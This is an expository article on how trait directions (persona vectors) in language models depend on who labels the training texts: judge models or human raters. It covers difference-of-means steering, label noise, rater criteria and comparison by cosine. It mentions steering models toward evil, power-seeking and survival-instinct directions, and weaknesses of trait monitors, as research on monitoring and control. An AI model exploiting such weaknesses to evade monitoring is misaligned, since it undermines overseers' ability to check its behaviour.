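# Stability of trait directions across human raters and judge models

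## What a trait direction is and who supplies its labels

A trait direction is a vector inside a language model that separates texts showing a trait, such as sycophancy, from texts that do not. Researchers compute it from texts that a person or another model has labelled, then use it to monitor the trait while the model runs or to steer the model towards or away from it. Many papers call these vectors persona vectors, after a 2025 paper of that name by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) lists steering, monitoring during fine-tuning and filtering unsafe training data among their uses. All of these uses depend on the labels, and people disagree about which answers are sycophantic. A different labeller might therefore produce a different direction, and any tool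 built on it might behave differently.

### Activations, means and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. The list usually holds a few thousand numbers, so an activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a trait direction is an arrow in that space.

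The usual way to find the arrow is the difference of means. Take a set of answers that show trait $t$, called $D_t^+$, and a set that do not, $D_t^-$. For each answer $x$, average the activations at layer $\ell$ over all the tokens of the answer, which gives a single vector $h_\ell(x)$. Then average within each set and subtract, as Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write it:

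$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

*SYNC* (2026), a paper on choosing layers for steering, justifies averaging over tokens on the grounds that a persona shows in an answer as a whole and not in any single token. The subtraction removes what two answers to the same question have in common. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the first number tracks the topic and the second tracks the trait. A rude and a polite answer about a lost wallet sit at (10, 4) and (10, 1), and a rude and a polite answer about cooking sit at (2, 5) and (2, 1). The rude mean is (6, 4.5) and the polite mean is (6, 1), so their difference is (0, 3.5), which keeps the trait but not the topic. Real activations cancel less neatly, and whatever tends to accompany the trait in the data, such as swearing or shorter answers in the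 case of rudeness, also survives the subtraction.

The approach also assumes that a trait corresponds to a straight line in the space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default character of chat models. They call this assumption "likely flawed" for the persona they examined, although steering along their direction did change the models' behavior.

The main alternative to a difference of means is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. It computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts the trait when the sum is positive. Training adjusts the weights $w$ to fit the predictions to the labels as closely as possible. The weights also form a direction, but it usually differs from the difference of means because training gives less weight to activation values that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Neural Transparency*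 (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), which presents an interface that predicts a custom chatbot's character from its instructions, notes that probes need extensive data collection and a training run, while a difference of means needs less data and no training. A probe takes its two classes directly from the labels, whereas in the persona-vector procedure the prompts sort the answers first and the labels mostly filter them.

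Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha \, v_{t,\ell}$$

Zeng and colleagues try strengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The typical length of an activation varies between models, and within one model over the course of training, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescale the push:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c \cdot \mu_\ell \cdot \frac{v_{t,\ell}}{\|v_{t,\ell}\|}$$

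Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of an activation at layer $\ell$. For the trait "evil" in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training checkpoints, $c = 0.5$ at layer 16, so the push is half as long as an average activation. The steering effect is the average trait score with the push minus the average score without it. In one example from a very early checkpoint, the model had to continue a sentence about a character named Alex who finds a security hole in a major system. Without steering, the model wrote advice about protecting yourself. With the evil direction added, it wrote that Alex takes control of the system by raising an army, and the scoring model gave this text 64.9 out of 100 for evil.

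Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether a push of that size in any direction would do the same. They tried random directions, and also directions computed from the same answers after switching each answer between the positive and negative groups with a probability of one half. Both kinds had effects near zero, while the real directions had effects 3 to 10 times as large. The second control is more useful for a question about labels because it changes only which answers are in which group. But the prompts determined the original groups, so this control confirms that the prompts' sorting matters and does not test the scoring model's contribution.

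### From a description to a direction

The 2025 procedure turns a short description of a trait into a direction with very little human work. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) briefly summarizes the original procedure, and other papers describe their own versions in more detail. The steps below combine these accounts.

1. Somebody picks a trait and describes it in a sentence or two. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, wrote the definitions of their 20 traits by hand. Lu and colleagues arrived at 240 traits with short descriptions by going back and forth with the model Claude Sonnet 4.
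2. A strong language model expands the description into five pairs of contrast prompts, forty questions and a rubric, the written instructions for scoring answers. In the template that Lu and colleagues print, the sample pair for impoliteness has one prompt demanding answers that are "impolite or harsh" and another demanding politeness and respect. The template forbids questions that ask for the trait outright, and it requires the rubric to be consistent with the prompts. The researchers choose the writing model, and the writing model chooses what the opposite of the trait looks like.
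3. The model under study answers the questions under each prompt. The original pipeline uses half of the forty questions for extraction and keeps the other half for testing. With ten answers per combination of prompt and question, that makes 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 answers on each side. Nobody has scored anything yet, but every answer already belongs to the positive or the negative side because of the prompt behind it.
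4. A judge model, which is a language model that scores texts by the rubric, gives each answer a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or marks it as a refusal. A separate score from 0 to 100 for coherence helps to keep garbled text out.
5. The researchers set a threshold, usually 50. An answer to a positive prompt stays in if the judge scored it above 50, and an answer to a negative prompt stays in if the score was below 50.
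6. The remaining answers go into the difference of means. One choice is left here, namely which activations to read. Robertson and colleagues compared the last token of the prompt with the average over the answer, and they built their steering vectors from the average because it steered better.
7. The researchers choose a layer and a strength, often by steering the model on held-back questions and having the judge score the results. Robertson and colleagues ran 50 trials per search and looked for the highest average of the trait score and the coherence score. For sycophancy the best setting was layer 31 with a coefficient of 1.5 in Gemma 3 27B, and layer 32 with a coefficient of 2.0 in Llama 3.3 70B.

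The judge model is therefore used in up to three steps, to filter the answers, to guide the choice of layer and strength, and to measure the steering effect. An experiment that swaps the judge in only one step tests only the judge's effect on that step. The trait description has a wider influence because the prompts, questions and rubric all derive from it. If the model that writes them misreads the description, the prompts and rubric will probably share the mistake, and it won't show in the scores. As a partial precaution, Karny and colleagues used a judge from a different company than the model that wrote their prompts.

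| Study | Models studied | Writer of the contrast prompts | Judge model | What enters the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karny and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Claude Haiku 3.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Answers on the intended side of 50 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Traits with at least ten prompt pairs scoring 50 or more points apart |
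| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B, Apertus-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reworking prompts for instruction-tuned models | GPT-4.1-mini | Answers that pass 50 on trait expression and on coherence |
| Robertson and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 12B | The differences from all 500 answer pairs |

Three of these four studies rely on the same small judge, which was also the judge in the 2025 paper. Similar behavior among their directions is therefore weak evidence about labels, because the labels came from one source. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, but keeps the threshold of 50 for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The risk-taking study uses no judge. It has five fixed prompt templates and twelve questions, with one answer each, and includes every answer in the mean.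 Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the filter necessary, especially for early checkpoints that can barely write. Both positions may be reasonable for the models in question, since a capable chat model told to be rude will mostly be rude, leaving little to filter out.

The procedure can also fail. Zeng and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-20b refuses to produce positive examples when the word "evil" appears in its instructions, so one of the two means can't be computed. They instead computed the direction in a fine-tuned version of the model that was less prone to refuse. Its answers averaged an evil score of 55.6 on the positive prompts and 3.8 on the negative prompts. Adding that direction to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6 at the best setting, which shows that the labels can come from text the steered model would not have written.

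### Traits that need a judgement

For some traits, the choice of labeller hardly matters. Robertson and colleagues include "numerical" among their 20 traits and define it as including many numbers and dates even when they are irrelevant to the request. People might disagree slightly about what counts as "many" or "irrelevant", but a short program can check whether an answer contains a number, and any two people checking would get the same result. The list also includes "sycophantic", "evil" and "humorous", for which no such program exists.

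Moskvoretskii and colleagues define sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true, so a rater has to judge both what the listener wants and what is true. An answer to a friend's question about a business idea might praise the friend's energy for two sentences before it mentions a serious risk. A rater who regards the praise as ordinary manners might give the answer 30, while another who finds it unearned might give it 60. With the threshold at 50, only the second rater's score keeps the answer in the positive set. Raters may also differ over which parts of the trait matter most. The ELEPHANT benchmark distinguishes emotional validation, indirectness and accepting a doubtful premise. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a model label their sycophantic answers for these parts, emotional validation was rare. They attribute profiles like this partly to their own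 prompts. Raters who consider emotional validation central to sycophancy would hardly recognise the trait in those answers.

Raters could also disagree about the other evaluative traits. The impolite character in the same study skips pleasantries because he thinks they are dishonest, and some people would call that candour. The study's definition of evil requires malice, but its first example of an evil answer is advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet and return the wallet empty, which a strict rater could attribute to greed. People also differ in which jokes they find funny.

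Researchers check their judges against people, but the checks are easy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of answers, one of which the judge had scored below 20 and the other above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and the other on 173 of 190, both 91%. Agreement was lowest for humour, at 87% and 86%. So people and the judge mostly agree on which of two very different answers shows more of the trait. But the filter's cutoff is 50, and the check included no answers scored between 20 and 70. Judges can also differ in how high they score overall. Robertson and colleagues found that three judges' average scores for the same answers differed by up to 19 points.

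When raters or judges disagree about sycophancy, there may be no fact independent of the rubric that settles who is right. Lu and colleagues list the difficulty of measuring "fuzzy" behaviours among their limitations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined a persona precisely, and they use a description plus a rubric as a working definition. Under that definition, a new rubric, or a judge who reads the old one differently, may slightly change the trait itself.

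### Two tests of stability

When two judges, or two groups of people, label answers for the same trait, each set of labels yields a direction. The standard way to compare the two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Another way is to add each direction to the same model, at the same layer and strength, and compare the steering effects.

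The angle between two directions doesn't determine whether they steer the model alike. Two directions at a wide angle may still steer alike if they differ mainly in components that have little effect on the later layers, and a narrow angle can hide a difference in a component that matters. The steering test also depends on the choice of judge, which is the problem it was meant to examine, because somebody has to score the steered text. If only the first judge does the scoring, the direction built from that judge's labels may have an advantage, so a fair comparison has both judges score the output of both directions.

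## How labels enter a direction, and which disagreements change it

How much two raters' trait directions differ depends on how the calculation uses their labels and on what the raters disagree about. Two raters can disagree on 40 of 100 texts and still produce the same direction, or disagree on only 15 and produce directions 27 degrees apart.

### Labels as filter

In the persona-vector procedure, the prompts determine whether an answer counts as positive or negative, and the judge's scores determine only which answers are kept. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which steers traits such as altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, applies the usual threshold of 50 to pairs of answers to the same question and keeps a pair only if both answers fall on the intended side. A positive answer that scores 51 counts as much as one that scores 99, and one that scores 10 is dropped with its partner instead of being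 moved to the negative side.

Other papers vary the procedure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a negative prompt that only instructs the model to be helpful, without naming an opposite trait. Lu and colleagues dropped whole traits based on their judge's scores, so the scores determined which traits got a direction.

Suppose two judges filter the same 100 positive answers. One keeps 72, the other keeps 70, and 68 answers are in both sets. Call the average activation of the shared answers $m$, that of the four answers only the first judge kept $a$, and that of the two only the second judge kept $b$. The two judges' positive averages then differ by

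$$\frac{4}{72}(a - m) - \frac{2}{70}(b - m)$$

In a bad case, the two judges' unshared answers lie on opposite sides of the shared ones, at right angles to the trait, and as far from them as the positive answers lie from the negative ones. The judges' averages still differ by only 8% of that distance. If the judges agree on the negative answers, the cosine between their two directions stays above 0.99.

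Two judges could produce similar directions even if they agreed no better than chance. If each kept 70 of 100 answers at random, they would share about 49, and both averages would still estimate the same mean, because the answers were already grouped by prompt. A high cosine between two filtered directions is therefore weak evidence that the judges understand the trait in the same way.

The filter matters more when few answers pass. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried three elicitation formats for evil, and 72% of the generated pairs passed with character descriptions, 28% with stories and 14% with dialogues. If two judges each keep 14 answers out of 100 and have only 8 in common, 43% of each average comes from answers the other judge rejected. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues swapped the judge, the cosines followed the same order as the pass rates, highest for character descriptions and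 lowest for dialogues.

### Labels as classes

Other studies use the labels to choose which texts count as positive. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six language models requests that conflict mildly with the values their developers train into them, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The same six models then labelled all the responses by a fixed rubric, without knowing which model wrote each one. Each response's class was the label given most often by the five models that hadn't written it. For the open model Llama 3.3 70B, he took the average activation for responses labelled "derail", in which the model asks for clarification instead of answering, and subtracted the average for all other responses. Adding this direction raised the rate of derailing from 0% to 86%.

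Changing a text's label affects a direction more than it affects a filter, because the text leaves one average and enters the other, which shifts both. Jalal-Kamali points out that a judge could read the reply to the grieving friend as compliance, as compliance with a disclaimer or as a redirection. Each reading would put the reply in a different class, so he relied on a panel.

### Slips, strictness and criteria

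Judges can disagree because of careless errors, different cutoffs or different ideas of the trait. How each affects a difference of means can be worked out with some algebra. These calculations use hypothetical judges, samples large enough for sampling noise to vanish, and labels treated as classes.

Start with a judge who understands the trait but sometimes slips. Assume that the slips have nothing to do with the activations once the true class of a text is given, so that a misfiled positive text looks like any other positive text. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the true class averages, PPV the share of positive labels that are correct, and NPV the share of negative labels that are correct. The texts with a positive label average $\text{PPV}\,\mu^+ + (1-\text{PPV})\,\mu^-$, and those with a negative label average $\text{NPV}\,\mu^- + (1-\text{NPV})\,\mu^+$. Subtracting gives

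$$v = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

These labelling errors shorten the vector without changing its direction. Suppose half the texts are truly positive, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the positive texts (its sensitivity) and 80% of the negative ones (its specificity). PPV is then 0.82 and NPV is 0.89, so the vector is scaled by a factor of 0.71. If only a tenth of the texts are positive, the factor falls to 0.32 with the same judge, because most of the texts it labels positive are actually negative.

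In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. They built directions for six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct, in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They built each direction from 800 pairs of answers and swapped the positive and negative answers in a growing share of the pairs. Swapping a share $p$ makes PPV and NPV both equal to $1-p$, so the formula gives a factor of $1-2p$, which is 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. Their measurements fit this pattern, with the swaps shortening the vector a lot but barely changing its angle. Steering became noticeably worse for most behaviours once they swapped more than 20% of the pairs. But they had fixed the steering strength on the clean data, so a shorter vector meant weaker steering, and they note that a method that also tunes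 the length could be almost immune to mislabelling.

If the labels are pure chance, PPV and NPV add up to 1 and the factor is zero. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports a similar case. Its class-mean direction changed a model's preference for the verdict "correct" over "incorrect" by 2.39 logits per unit of steering, while directions from shuffled labels changed it by 0.0018 (logits are the raw scores from which a model chooses its next token). Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a harsher shuffled control, in which they scaled the leftover noise to the length of the real direction before adding it. Even so, in 8 of 10 tests the shuffled and random directions lowered the sycophancy score, while the real one raised it by as much as 42.5 points.

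Judges may also agree on how the texts rank but put the cutoff in different places. Let $z$ be the strength of the trait in a text, and assume that the average activation is linear in it, $E[h \mid z] = a + bz$. For any cutoff $\tau$,

$$v = b\,\big(E[z \mid z > \tau] - E[z \mid z \le \tau]\big)$$

The cutoff affects only the number in brackets, so all such judges get the same direction, $b$. If the trait scores follow a bell curve, a judge who marks the top 10% of texts gets a vector 22% longer than a judge who marks the top half. The average scores that Robertson and colleagues' three judges gave the same answers differed by up to 19 points. If the judges differed only in strictness, they would still get identical directions.

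A different criterion does rotate the direction. Suppose one judge counts only agreement with false claims as sycophancy, and another also counts warmth, with weight $k$. Assume that the two properties vary independently across the texts, with equally wide bell curves, and that the model represents them along perpendicular axes $u$ and $w$ of equal length. The first judge's vector then points along $u$ and the second's along $u + kw$, and the cosine between them is

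$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

This is 0.89 if warmth has half the weight of false agreement and 0.71 if the weights are equal.

The result also depends on the texts. If warmth and false agreement have a correlation of 0.5 in the data, the cosine for equal weights rises from 0.71 to 0.95. The judges' definitions of sycophancy differ as much as before, but the data now has too few texts that are warm and truthful, or cold and false, to separate those definitions. Some researchers add such texts on purpose. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses conversations in which a professor states a belief and asks the model for its own. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the model agrees. A judge who treats all agreement as sycophantic would mislabel these examples, and the direction would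 shift towards agreement in general.

Anderson and colleagues replaced some of the pairs with pairs for a different behaviour, which rotated the vector towards that second behaviour. Steering with the vector often also produced the second behaviour, though not in every model. Steering still mostly produced the intended behaviour when they had replaced no more than 10 to 20% of the data, so they warn that the added behaviour may go unnoticed. They changed the texts and not the labels, so the parallel with a judge's criterion is loose.

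They also tested a robust average, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data. It restored much of the length lost to swapped labels. But when they mixed power-seeking examples into the wealth-seeking data, the robust average moved closer to power seeking because it treated the wealth-seeking examples as outliers. The directions for these two behaviours have a cosine of 0.77. Raters with related but different criteria could cause the same problem, and a statistical method can't determine which of them has the right idea of the trait.

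### Why kappa and cosine can part

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If a lenient judge marks 50 of 100 texts as sycophantic and a strict one marks 10 of those 50, they agree on 60 texts, the 10 that both mark and the 50 that neither marks. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which most researchers would consider poor, even though the cosine between their directions is 1 under the assumptions above.

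The table gives both numbers for the invented judges. In the first row, half the texts are truly positive and the two judges make errors independently. In the last two rows, each judge marks half of the texts.

| What the two judges do | Kappa | Cosine in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Both slip at random, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 | 0.49 | 1 |
| One marks 50% of the texts, the other the top 10% | 0.20 | 1 |
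| One also counts a second property at half weight | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| One also counts a second property at equal weight | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A kappa near 0.5 can thus occur with identical directions or with directions 45 degrees apart. To distinguish these cases, researchers must check which texts the judges disagree on. Random errors occur across all kinds of texts. Differences in strictness affect only the texts between the two cutoffs, with the same judge always giving the stricter label. A second criterion produces a pattern in the disputed texts, such as most of them being unusually warm or cold.

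Kappa also depends on how fine the labels are, as Jalal-Kamali's panel illustrates. He asked the models to leave value considerations out of their reasoning, and the judges sorted the responses into five labels. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.90 for whether a model resisted the instruction or complied, 0.81 for which of two ways it resisted, and only 0.41 for which of three ways it complied. This last disagreement pulled kappa for all five labels down to 0.59. A direction for resistance would depend only on whether a model resisted or complied, since all three ways of complying belong to the same class, so the overall figure would make the direction look less reliable than it is.

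He also cites a 2024 study in which human annotators agreed with each other at 0.49 to 0.54 and with model judges at 0.31 to 0.49. Agreement scores like these don't show whether humans and models would produce different directions.

### Where the assumptions fail

Studies often use small samples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a linear probe for each moral theme, such as care versus harm, on 32 pairs of texts. With 64 examples and 2,049 parameters, a probe's direction may be noisy even if it classifies well. The study therefore redrew the 32 pairs at random 200 times, with repeats allowed, and retrained the probe each time. It counts a direction as stable if the retrained directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

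Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how fast this noise shrinks. A concept activation vector is a direction for a concept such as "striped", which researchers usually obtain by training a classifier to tell examples of the concept from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that when the concept examples stay fixed and the random ones are redrawn, the vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, tables, text and image-text combinations, with $N$ between 10 and 300, agreed with the theory. The difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

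Random labeling errors make the problem worse because they shorten the vector but leave the noise about as large. If the vector shrinks to 0.71 of its length, a researcher needs roughly twice as many texts to get an equally precise direction. A strict judge's direction is also less precise, because if it marks only 10 of 100 texts positive, their average is noisy. Some of the distance between two judges' directions may therefore be sampling noise, which a fair comparison has to correct for. Even with labels from the same panel, the two directions for "derail" that Jalal-Kamali computed from separate sets of items had a cosine of 0.82.

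A judge's strictness changes the direction if the representation is curved. Suppose 50 texts with no sycophancy sit at (0, 0), 40 with mild sycophancy sit at (1, 0), and 10 with extreme sycophancy sit at (2, 1), because extreme flattery also involves something that mild flattery lacks. A judge who marks both the mild and extreme texts as sycophantic gets the vector (1.2, 0.2), while one who marks only the extreme texts gets (1.56, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.92. If the extreme texts sat at (2, 0), on a straight line with the others, the cosine would be 1.

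Slips may also depend on style. Jalal-Kamali cites earlier findings that model judges favour long answers and their own writing, although the judges in his panel showed little preference for their own outputs. Suppose the earlier judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, wrongly marks only long negative texts as positive. The positive class then contains too many long texts and the negative class too few, so length enters the direction. If those long texts differ from the average negative text by as much as the two true classes differ from each other, and at right angles to the trait, the cosine with the correct direction falls from 1 to 0.87. These slips act like a second criterion, even though the judge's instructions never mention length.

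Direct evidence is lacking on how style-dependent labelling errors affect trait directions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a related 2022 result that BERT, an older language model, coped well with artificial random errors in its training labels but got much worse with realistic errors that depended on the example. Tests that swap labels at random may therefore overstate how well directions hold up to real raters' errors.

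Even correct labels can produce a direction that encodes more than the trait. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. It subtracts the average activation of 50 aligned responses from that of 50 misaligned ones, and cautions that the result may also encode differences in content or style. If two judges agreed on all 100 labels, their directions would have a cosine of 1 and would share any such flaw.

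### Difference of means against classifier weights

The same labels can also produce two directions if researchers use different methods, because a linear classifier's weights depend on how the activations scatter around the class averages as well as on the averages themselves. If both classes follow bell curves with the same scatter $\Sigma$ (the matrix of variances and covariances), the best weights are

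$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Suppose the trait raises the first coordinate by 1 and doesn't affect the second, while the topic of the text moves both coordinates together, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). The classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), because the second coordinate indicates how much of the first comes from the topic, and the negative weight subtracts that part. The cosine between the difference of means and the classifier's weights is 0.78. The classifier detects the trait better than the difference of means does, but steering along its weights would also lower the second coordinate, which the trait doesn't affect.

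Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) described this problem for image models in *Navigating Neural Space*. They showed that a classifier's weights change direction to compensate for signals unrelated to the concept, which they called distractors. They proposed using a "pattern" vector instead, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference of means. To test it, they added known features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the activations changed. The pattern vector was closer to the true change than the classifier's weights at all 13 layers they examined, although the classifier separated the classes better. Researchers rarely know the true change for sycophancy, because they can't add it to a text without changing something else.

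Wenkmann and Garreau, however, report that the methods they compared gave very similar vectors. Both results can be right, because a classifier's direction matches the difference of means if the scatter is equal in all directions, and a strong penalty on large weights also pulls the classifier towards it.

Bajwa and Poesio compared the classifier and the difference of means for both detection and steering, using identical labels in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scaled every direction so that one unit covered the gap between the class averages, which kept differences in length out of the comparison. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, the classifier detected the behaviour better and the difference of means steered better, as earlier studies had suggested. The results were reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. So researchers who change both the rater and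 the method can't attribute a change in the direction to the rater.

Cosine is an imperfect way to compare two classifiers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the cosine between truthfulness probes correlates only moderately, at 0.59, with how well a probe trained on one task works on another. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, but an ordinary cosine weights them equally. A cosine that weights directions by this variation predicted transfer almost perfectly.

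Probes and differences of means can both pick up irrelevant features in the data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They amplified the features that best distinguished positive from negative examples and then recomputed the vectors. Steering success rose by 4 to 16% across six concepts for both methods. The labels did not change, so the gain came from handling the activations differently. However, if a rater's labels mostly track warmth, this method will amplify features of warmth.

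Wrong labels do more damage when a network learns its concepts from them. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied image classifiers that first predict concepts such as "grey back" and then use them to name a bird species. When they flipped each concept label in the training data independently with 40% probability, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, and species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than the average. These were right only 39.6% of the time, while the others stayed at 98.6%.

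The authors suspect that ambiguous concepts suffer most and that noise makes rare concepts harder to learn. The formula for random slips also predicts a larger effect for rare concepts. With 40% of the labels flipped, the difference of means keeps a fifth of its length if half the examples show the concept, but only 7% if a tenth of them do. The collapse in species accuracy doesn't carry over to trait directions, because the language model is already trained and the labels only determine which average each activation goes into.

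## How to compare two directions

Suppose two judges label answers for sycophancy and the cosine between their directions is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. To tell whether the judges found the same thing, we need to compare 0.8 with the cosine between two random directions, between the directions for two different traits, and between two directions from a single judge who labelled two separate sets of texts.

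### Random directions

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. With 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.8 is about fifty standard deviations above zero.

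*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to directions that make a model mention, in its written reasoning, a hint planted in the prompt. The paper treats any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. This is correct for 4,096 dimensions, but for 2,560, the smallest number used in the paper, 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

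Comparing a cosine with those expected between uniformly random directions is also too lenient a test for real activations, which vary far more along some directions than others. Averages computed from noise therefore tend to differ along the same few directions. Suppose ten directions each carry 5% of the variance and the other 4,086 share the remaining half. The cosine between two directions computed from pure noise then has a standard deviation of 0.16, ten times the 0.016 expected for uniformly random directions. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore only about 1.3 standard deviations from zero, rather than 13.

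### What different traits have in common

Two judges' directions for sycophancy should also be closer to each other than to directions for other traits. If two judges' power-seeking directions had a similarity of 0.77, they would be no closer than the directions for power seeking and wealth seeking were in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

Part of this similarity comes from how researchers build the directions. If they subtract the same neutral average from every trait's average, all the directions start from the same point. For example, if the neutral, angry and happy averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from neutral to angry and from neutral to happy then have a cosine of 0.5, even though the angry average is no closer to the happy one than to the neutral one. The persona-vector procedure gives each trait its own negative prompts, but the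 opposites of evil, impolite and sycophantic probably all resemble a decent, honest assistant, which could have a similar effect.

Shared templates may make two directions more similar. Nguyen and colleagues built directions for four kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of grading code, from templated texts that either mentioned or ignored the hint. Within each of three models, the average cosine between directions for different hints was 0.71 to 0.88. Some of this similarity is real, because the behaviour was the same in each case, but the texts' common format may also have contributed.

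Researchers often deal with common components by centring, which means subtracting an overall average before computing cosines. This matters for activations because they tend to point in roughly the same direction. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves them pointing in opposite directions. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in UniAR, a model that writes text and generates images. Pairs of random text activations from its middle layers had an average cosine of 0.75, which fell to 0.17 after the researchers rescaled the activations to equal length and centred them.

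Centring the activations doesn't change a difference of means, because the same constant is subtracted from both means and cancels. A constant offset in the activations therefore can't explain a high cosine between two trait directions. Researchers can also centre the directions themselves by subtracting the average direction over all traits. This changes the directions and shifts the neutral point of the cosine scale. If $k$ directions of equal length add up to zero, their pairwise cosines average $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.33 for four traits. With four traits centred this way, a cosine of −0.3 between evil and humour wouldn't mean that the model represents them as opposites.

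### The same judge twice

Even two estimates of the same direction won't have a cosine of 1, because each comes from a limited number of texts. The split-half cosine measures how far below 1 the cosine falls. Researchers divide the texts into two halves at random, compute the direction in each half with the same judge's labels, and take the cosine between the two. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between its directions for missed cases and false alarms with each direction's split-half cosine instead of with 1. Jalal-Kamali's 0.82 for "derail" is the same kind of reference point.

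Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for what to expect from a difference of means. Let $n$ be the number of texts in each class before splitting, and let $g$ be the typical gap between the class averages in one dimension, measured in standard deviations. Slightly rearranged, the formula is

$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{4}{n g^2}}$$

The numerator comes from the true difference between the classes, which both halves share. Noise lengthens each estimate but, on average, doesn't change their dot product, so it appears only in the denominator.

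Varshney tested the formula on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The gap was 0.84 to 1.57 standard deviations per dimension, depending on the layer. The measured split-half cosines ran from 0.979 to 0.994 and never differed from the prediction by more than 0.001. (Varshney calls this value a noise floor, because a cosine below it suggests a real difference.)

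Harmful and harmless requests differ in almost everything, including their topics. A trait such as sycophancy may separate the texts much less, and the formula then predicts far lower values:

| Gap per dimension, in standard deviations | Split-half cosine, 100 texts per class | Split-half cosine, 1,000 texts per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

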